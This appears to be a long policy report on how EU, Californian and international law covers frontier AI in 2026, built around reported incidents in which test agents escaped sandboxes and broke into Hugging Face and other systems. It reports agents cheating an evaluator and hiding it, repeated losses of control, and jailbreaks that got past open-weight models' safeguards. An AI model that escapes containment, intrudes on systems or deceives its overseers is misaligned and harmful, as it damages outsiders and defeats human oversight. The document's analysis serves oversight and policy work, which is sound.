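The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and those whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers had received no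 request because officials were already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient. Officials wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any victims were based in the EU. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the office's first requests covered security, among other subjects, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

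A request for information puts some pressure on a company, even though it doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. A refusal or a misleading answer is "finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. The Commission could therefore fine a company over its answers even if a court later decided that the test was exempt, although the company would surely argue that an exempt activity was outside the Commission's authority.

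Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The office has limited capacity for two cases of this size. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The investigations also carry a political risk, since President Trump threatened retaliation over an EU fine on Google that month.

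### The incidents under California's SB 53

SB 53 was in force throughout, and its duties extend to models a company uses only internally, but it probably did not require Anthropic to file a report. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to file one.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The damage was also far below the billion dollars that a catastrophic risk involves. If nobody is physically hurt, an agent can escape its developer's control and attack another company for days without falling under the provision on loss of control.

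The remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The UN's scientific panel says OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The provision excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but that may not help OpenAI, because it designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception of the company. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which seems plausible for a prototype that can break into a well-defended company without human direction. Anthropic's models mostly believed what they had been told about the simulation, and the company's account describes no attempt to deceive it.

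If OpenAI did have to report, the 15 days would have started on 20 July at the latest and ended by 4 August. California keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders can't tell whether the company sent one.

SB 53's other duties might be more useful. If OpenAI promised a kind of monitoring in its published safety framework but didn't carry it out, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation without proving that a critical safety incident had occurred. OpenAI's summaries for the Office of Emergency Services should also cover any assessment it made of these internal risks.

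### Computer-crime law and the private suit

Hacking laws apply whether or not a model is on the market, but they usually require a guilty state of mind. The main American federal statute punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff started a test, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company intended the access, not just that staff were careless about the sandbox.

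A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is trying a civil claim instead. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST also relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". It contends that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

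The new law rules out one excuse, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alert of 27 June helps show knowledge, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Knowing that agents were misbehaving there is not the same as knowing that they would attack Hugging Face. The statute also gives the right to sue to the owner of the computer or data who suffers a loss. LASST did not own the servers, and Hugging Face, which did, has thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

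### The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Stanciuc reports two claims, public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definitions.

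Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. It alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites, and that some reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. It also says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Several of these allegations rest on what OpenAI itself told the state. The company objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. Anthropic's and Google's disclosures partly support this, but other companies' failures are a weak defence to a nuisance claim.

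California wants a court order that would make OpenAI stop the harm, repayment of profits, and 2,500 dollars per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would be small:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

But the unfair-competition claim is about misleading the public, so the state could try to count each misleading statement or each person misled as a separate violation, which would greatly raise the total. The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 doesn't authorize anyone to do.

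The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. These demands work like subpoenas, and the commission can ask a court to enforce them. Like the EU's requests, they are not findings of wrongdoing. To act against either company, the commission would probably need to show that the company misled people about its safety or exposed consumers to serious harm they could not avoid.

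### Who had to report, and how fast

| Law | Did it require a report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | The AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not for Anthropic, possibly for OpenAI | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | No, not yet in force | State authorities | 72 hours from 2027 |
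| EU data protection law | Only if the break-in put people's personal data at risk, and then from the organisation holding the data | The national data protection authority | 72 hours |
| Computer-crime laws | No | Nobody | None |
| FTC's consumer-protection powers | No, but companies must answer its demands | The FTC | The date in the demand |

The clearest duty in the table falls on the victim. Hugging Face might have had to report a leak of European users' data within 72 hours, while the company whose agents caused it could argue that it had no duty to report anything. Relying on the victim to report makes sense for ordinary hacking, because hackers don't report themselves, but it makes less sense when the agents' operator is an identifiable company with logs of what they did.

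If the EU code's five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report and Anthropic until 29 July. But it is doubtful that the Act required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 55's reporting duty concerns models already on the market, which left no clear channel for reporting the OpenAI incident to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident raises further doubt because it lists harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but doesn't mention hacking, which the voluntary code adds.

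### Rules that begin at release

Developers have to run dangerous-capability tests before release and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the protections on their released products would have detected or blocked what happened. If so, a law that applies only from release covers the better-protected version of a model but not the version that broke into other people's computers.

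The exemption still has a good reason behind it. Testing makes released models safer, and a company that risked a fine for every alarming result might test less or check its logs less closely. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it chose to look. But this is mainly an argument against punishing companies for what a contained test reveals, and it is much weaker when a test harms an outsider who never agreed to take part.

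Under the Commission's theory, the Act would apply only after an escape has affected the EU market, so it could help with penalties and investigation but not with containment. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-market tests, since public knowledge of the Hugging Face case depends on what two companies chose to disclose. A reporting duty would have got OpenAI's case to officials sooner, but it would not have helped with Anthropic's first break-in, in April, because nobody knew about it until July. To prevent that break-in, someone had to check that the connection was closed before the test began, and none of these laws specifically required that check.

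## The search for an international agreement, 2025 to 2026

Campaigners and diplomats were already seeking an international agreement when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident made their work much more urgent, and from September 2026 leaders signed several declarations on frontier AI in quick succession, none of them legally binding.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a ban on something too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the call, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed it. The signatories included eleven former heads of state and ministers, but no governments.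 Some senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but none of the leading American developers did.

The organisers left the choice of red lines to negotiators but offered examples, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, or releasing a hacking agent that could disrupt critical infrastructure without controls on its use. They argued that such bans are the minimum rival states can agree on, because no government wants a disaster that crosses borders. That is plausible for nuclear launches, but a ban on hacking agents is harder to write because it must define how capable an agent has to be to fall under it, and the same agent can help defenders find security flaws.

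By 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had reached no agreement on red lines. They had made some formal progress on autonomous weapons, one of the organisers' examples. On 21 November they agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

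### The UN bodies and the testing network

In August 2025, a month before the red lines call, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and both deal only with civilian AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, places them in a longer effort that includes the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which all 193 member states promised closer cooperation on AI.

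The United States has opposed a larger UN role throughout. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. The panel went ahead, and its brief on the OpenAI incident gave governments a common account of what happened. But the panel can't demand a company's logs, so its account depends largely on what companies disclose.

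Separately, government testing institutes launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The members have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ, which is necessary if one country is ever to rely on another's results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. China is not a member. The network can't make a company or a government share a model, as Britain found in autumn 2026 when the US government asked American developers to withhold theirs.

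### The summits of 2026

India hosted a large AI summit in New Delhi in February. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They could all accept it because it was voluntary and mostly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits. Kratsios told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

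The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States but not China, met at Evian in France in June. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November said the AI meeting there had helped prepare for cooperation. But a G7 meeting creates no legal duties, and this one didn't soften the American position. On 25 June the State Department official Jacob Helberg announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Helberg urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth, and the administration again rejected a global framework, as Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

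China was building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed in July 2025. By September 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was describing the Shanghai-based body as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Brookings' July briefing paper *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the growing split between the two countries.

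### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as the General Assembly's main week opened, Norway and Finland led a group of leaders in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, counted 22 countries, apparently because there were 22 names, but two were Finnish and one was the Commission's president. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not on the first list. Other leaders can still endorse the call.

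The signatories made three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation
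- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for binding safety measures, which is only partly right. The signatories used the word "mandatory", but they addressed that request to companies, and no leader promised to pass a law requiring the tests or named a penalty for skipping them. The Commission's president could sign without taking on anything new because the EU already has such a law for models on its market, whereas Kenya or Australia would have to pass one.

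The focus on testing before deployment also fits poorly with the incidents that prompted the call. Its signatories mention AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems. Those AI systems were undergoing the same kind of test that the signatories want to make compulsory. More tests of that kind would need better containment, which none of the three requests mentions.

The institution in the third request would be the biggest change, because no existing body can call governments together when a model crosses a danger threshold. It would also need someone to report that a model had crossed one. For now the leaders have asked only that UN members explore the idea, without a deadline or a negotiating forum.

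Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted laws. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous research, and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. A single government can do most of this without a treaty. Market bans would hurt a large developer if all 20 countries and the rest of the EU imposed them, but hardly at all if only one small country did.

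### The Security Council meeting

AI was mentioned in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump's statement was among the most dismissive. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi Jinping's.

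France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, called a ministerial meeting for 23 September. The Council had held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this one as the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

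Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast, accurate incident reports, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier models can do.

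The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons however a state makes them, so Amodei's proposed ban would add little for states in the convention unless it included the verification that the convention lacks. Incident reporting is the easier place to start, because both a scientist worried about catastrophe and the head of a company with much to lose from disclosure asked for it.

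The permanent members were much further apart. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), France wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism, while Russia said each state should decide its own controls. Britain asked for safe models and transparent companies. Kratsios said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China supported a leading role for the UN, more influence for developing countries, and a global framework with broad consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) therefore described China as not opposed to international oversight. But much of Fu's speech was about access to technology, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) from the Chinese news site 东南网. Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. This objection suits a government facing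 American chip controls. China may sincerely want UN oversight, but it hasn't said publicly which inspections its own developers would accept.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540 on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, but this meeting was only a briefing. A binding resolution would need to avoid vetoes from the United States, China and Russia, and after these speeches at least two look likely.

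### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The French presidency published the outcome as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on child protection at the Paris Peace Forum the same week (*UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, The National, 2026).

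The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list a day later named nine governments and nine companies. Three governments had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared. The nine governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

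Under its first commitment, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. This would be useful on its own, because today two companies can test for the same danger and report scores that nobody can compare. The signatories expect the network of testing institutes to help.

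The commitment on shutdowns goes further than the Call for Control. Developers promise to build in fail-safe ways to stop any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. If the company from the earlier examples had signed, it would need a way to stop its model during the training run and the four months of internal use, whereas the three American state laws require no shutdown mechanism at any stage. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open weights that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that someone will strip out an open model's safeguards, a technique called abliteration, but they promise no specific countermeasure.

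A shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody decides to use it. The declaration sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and the companies agreed to no shared limits on risk. A better shutdown mechanism would have made no difference in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, which helped to organise the red lines call, complained that the declaration is too weak.

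The third commitment is to early warning. The signatories want to share information on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. That would cover an agent that has escaped but not yet hurt anyone, which California's SB 53 mostly doesn't. But the wording is weak. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a company that waited a month to tell anyone about an escape would not clearly have broken its promise.

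Elsewhere, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment has force in France, where the AI Act applies, but in Britain no authority yet has such standards to enforce. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Legislation settling that responsibility would help foreign victims.

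### Which developers and governments are missing

Most of the leading AI developers come from two countries that did not sign in Paris, and most of the signatories have none.

| Developer | Home state | Did the company sign? | Did the home state sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | United States | Yes | No |
| Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI | United States | No | No |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | China | No | No |
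| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes |

The other four companies on the Dutch list are Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of Britain. Only three of the nine companies, Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia, have a home government that signed.

Although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, the absence of the United States matters because only a developer's home government can easily inspect its laboratories. France can use the AI Act to keep OpenAI out of its market, but this works much less well while a model is being trained than after it is on sale. The absence of Chinese companies is a different problem, because they make the best open-weight models.

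### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal and distinguishes it from both the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes.

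Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published the commitment Xi and President Biden had made to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

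An incident channel could still be more useful than another declaration. If an American agent got into a Chinese power grid during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But officials in Washington might not know about the escape in time to explain it. No federal law requires developers to report one to them, and OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. For the channel to work, American companies would first have to report escapes promptly to their own government.

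### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to bring both countries, which are members, into a wider agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported the plan to take international AI standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November as the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

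The compact has no text to sign. The G20's declarations aren't legally binding, and it works by consensus, so the United States could remove independent checks from the draft by refusing them. Britain would then have to choose between a weak text that every member accepts and a stronger one without the United States, where most leading developers are based. The attempt is still worthwhile because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Even a modest agreement on incident reports that both joined would reach further than the Paris Declaration does now.

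Companies signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, two months after King Charles III held the meeting at a Scottish country house that led to them. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", human control, and care for the environment.

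LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. No government is enforcing them, so they are best treated as a company pledge. Google signed them but stayed out of the Paris Declaration, which has more specific commitments on shutdowns and testing. Because the principles are more general, a company could more easily argue that it had kept them.

### Whether declarations lead to laws

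Supporters of these texts can point to Seoul, where companies promised safety frameworks of the kind later included in the EU's code and California's law. In an older example from nuclear safety, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting radiation releases across borders in 1985, and governments used them as the basis for a binding convention within five months of Chernobyl. Without the guidelines, they would probably have taken longer. On this view, lawmakers can use the Paris Declaration's wording on shutdowns and early warning, which three of the most important American companies have already accepted.

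The Soviet Union, however, had not followed the guidelines when reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded, and only the accident made governments turn them into law. The Seoul pledge influenced the content of laws that politicians were already trying to pass. The EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 when the companies made their promises. Seoul is therefore much weaker evidence that a pledge can start legislation where there is none.

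Critics fear that a declaration lets a government look active while it puts off a law. Britain is the clearest case. It signed in Paris and is leading work on the Manchester Compact, and Burnham cites the need for international principles as a reason to delay a British law. Putting the principles first is defensible if they arrive in 2027 and a bill follows. If American objections stall the compact, Britain will have waited for an agreement it could not control, while companies go on deciding which models its institute may test. The Paris text does not require Britain to wait. Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway could each make its shutdown commitment a legal duty for developers that operate there, but none had done so by early December.

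## Frontier risks that the laws leave uncovered

The EU, California, China and South Korea have binding rules that apply to frontier models. The Council of Europe has a treaty, but it still lacks the ratifications to enter into force and so requires nothing yet. In the table below, "binding" means that companies must deal with the risk and an authority can check and penalise them. "Partial" means that a rule covers only some cases, leaves the standard to the company, or is in dispute. The last column shows what the treaty would do once in force.

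| Risk | EU | California | China | South Korea | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Binding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Large cyberattacks | Binding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Loss of control of a released model | Binding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Harm during tests and internal use | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
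| A dangerous model going on sale without official approval | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Copies of open weights that survive a recall | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A dangerous model below the compute threshold | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Damage in another country that nobody has warned | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
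| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only the EU column contains the word "binding". For the first three risks, California's coverage is partial because developers set their own danger thresholds, and China's is partial because officials mainly test content. South Korea's is partial because the government has not yet named a model that meets its criteria.

### Permission to train or release a model

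None of the five requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The closest control is the US export licence for advanced chips, which depends on who will use the hardware, not on what the model can do.

Suppose the company from the earlier examples finishes its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model, and its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. In California, the company must follow its published safety framework, but it can rewrite the framework first, and no official can block the launch. In the EU, it must reduce the risk and send the AI Office a model report by the release date. The office can order the model off the market, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model, so sales could begin before the office finishes reading the report. South Korea's ministry can order a company to correct a breach, but only if the system meets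 all three of the law's conditions.

China's internet regulator could keep the chatbot from the Chinese public by refusing the filing, but its officials would first have to ask about nerve agents. Even after a refusal, the company could keep using the model internally or sell it abroad.

Governments can sometimes restrict a finished model without a law on frontier models. The United States did so in June 2026 when it put an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. But an export control only limits who can have a model abroad, so the developer can still build it and use it at home.

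Lawmakers have had good reasons to avoid licensing. Officials who approve models need a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody has a reliable test for most frontier risks. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) favour the Act's usual approach, in which the law sets principles and companies work out the details with the authorities, arguing that it allows for different methods and can lower costs. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the paper.) A licence could also become a political tool. The US government was willing to cut off Britain's testers for a time in 2026, and it might treat a foreign company's licence application no better.

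These objections are much weaker when the developer's own tests have found the danger, because a test doesn't have to be perfect to justify acting on a bad result. But outside China, no official clearly has the power to act on such a result before the model is released.

### Why a recall cannot retrieve open weights

A recall works well for a closed model, because the company can switch off access on its own servers and every customer loses the model at once. It also works reasonably well for cars, which have registered owners and are hard to copy. Neither is true of a weights file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes

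(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. The developer could obey a recall order in full by deleting its own upload while thousands of copies stayed in use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for this.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete cyber exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. But Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported, in *How Far Behind the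 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers simply tried again.

If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with more than 10^25 operations and uploaded it to a site open to Europeans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply. The Commission could fine the company or order a recall, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain. Chinese law may not have covered the upload. Releasing models openly also helps defenders. Hugging Face's security team, for example, used another of Z.ai's models during the July break-in.

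A recall comes too late, so it matters how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the overall gap at about three months on 3 December 2026, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

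The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested an older model on different tasks, so the two estimates don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

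These estimates all exclude unreleased models, so an ability may have existed for longer than they suggest. Even so, three to seven months is very little time for a legislature or regulator, given that South Korea's grace period alone lasts at least a year. High running costs won't deter attackers either. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

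### Dangerous models below the thresholds

A training-compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures a model's capabilities only indirectly. Meyers and colleagues expect compute to become a less reliable guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve their models.

One of these is distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) produces text that a developer uses to train a smaller one (the student). Suppose the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model, which has 400 billion parameters, writes one trillion tokens for this purpose. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token:

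2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on that text and nine trillion other tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Even if a regulator adds the two, they total 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold and less than 3% of California's. The student won't match its teacher at everything, but it is dangerous if it keeps even one dangerous skill. According to Meyers and colleagues, developers commonly use distillation to offer a popular model in several sizes, and many people regard it as the main reason for DeepSeek's success.

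The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance also keeps falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months. If that continued, the computation for an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fall to California's threshold in eight months and to the EU's in just under three years.

The thresholds exclude the computation a model does after training. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one attempt at that token limit takes about 8 × 10^19 operations. A thousand attempts take 8 × 10^22, or 0.2% of the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the first training example. An attacker can therefore use much more computation after training without coming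 near any legal threshold. The benefit of doing so has limits, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model for eleven steps and then stalled.

The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below its threshold, but someone has to notice the model first. This is harder because providers of such models don't have to report serious incidents, even if people die. Meyers and colleagues point out that, unless a product built on the model counts as high-risk, the only reporting duty under the Act falls on the company that built the product, through the EU's general product safety rules. That company may know very little about the model.

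California's law doesn't let officials designate a model. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The American state laws leave a different gap because their heaviest duties depend on revenue. In California, New York and Illinois, these duties apply only to companies that took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. If a company starts selling a frontier model in January 2027 and takes in 2 billion dollars that year, it does not count as large until January 2028. A laboratory that releases its model weights for free might never reach the threshold, though its releases are the hardest to reverse. A model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales, so sparing small firms the paperwork makes less sense here than in most kinds of regulation.

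Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly argue that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so a threshold helps officials learn what to look for before smaller models catch up. This supports having a threshold, but it does little to justify a law that exempts models below it from almost every requirement.

### Warning other countries

Suppose the company is testing its new model in California when an agent escapes and disrupts a mobile-payment network in Kenya for two days. The model isn't yet on sale anywhere. Nobody is hurt, but Kenyan businesses lose $40 million.

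Under California's SB 53, the company probably has nothing to report, because the provision on loss of control applies only when someone is killed or injured. If somebody had died, the company would have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office could pass the report to the federal government, but would have no duty to do that or to warn Kenya. New York and Illinois will set a shorter reporting deadline from 2027, but their reports also go only to state authorities.

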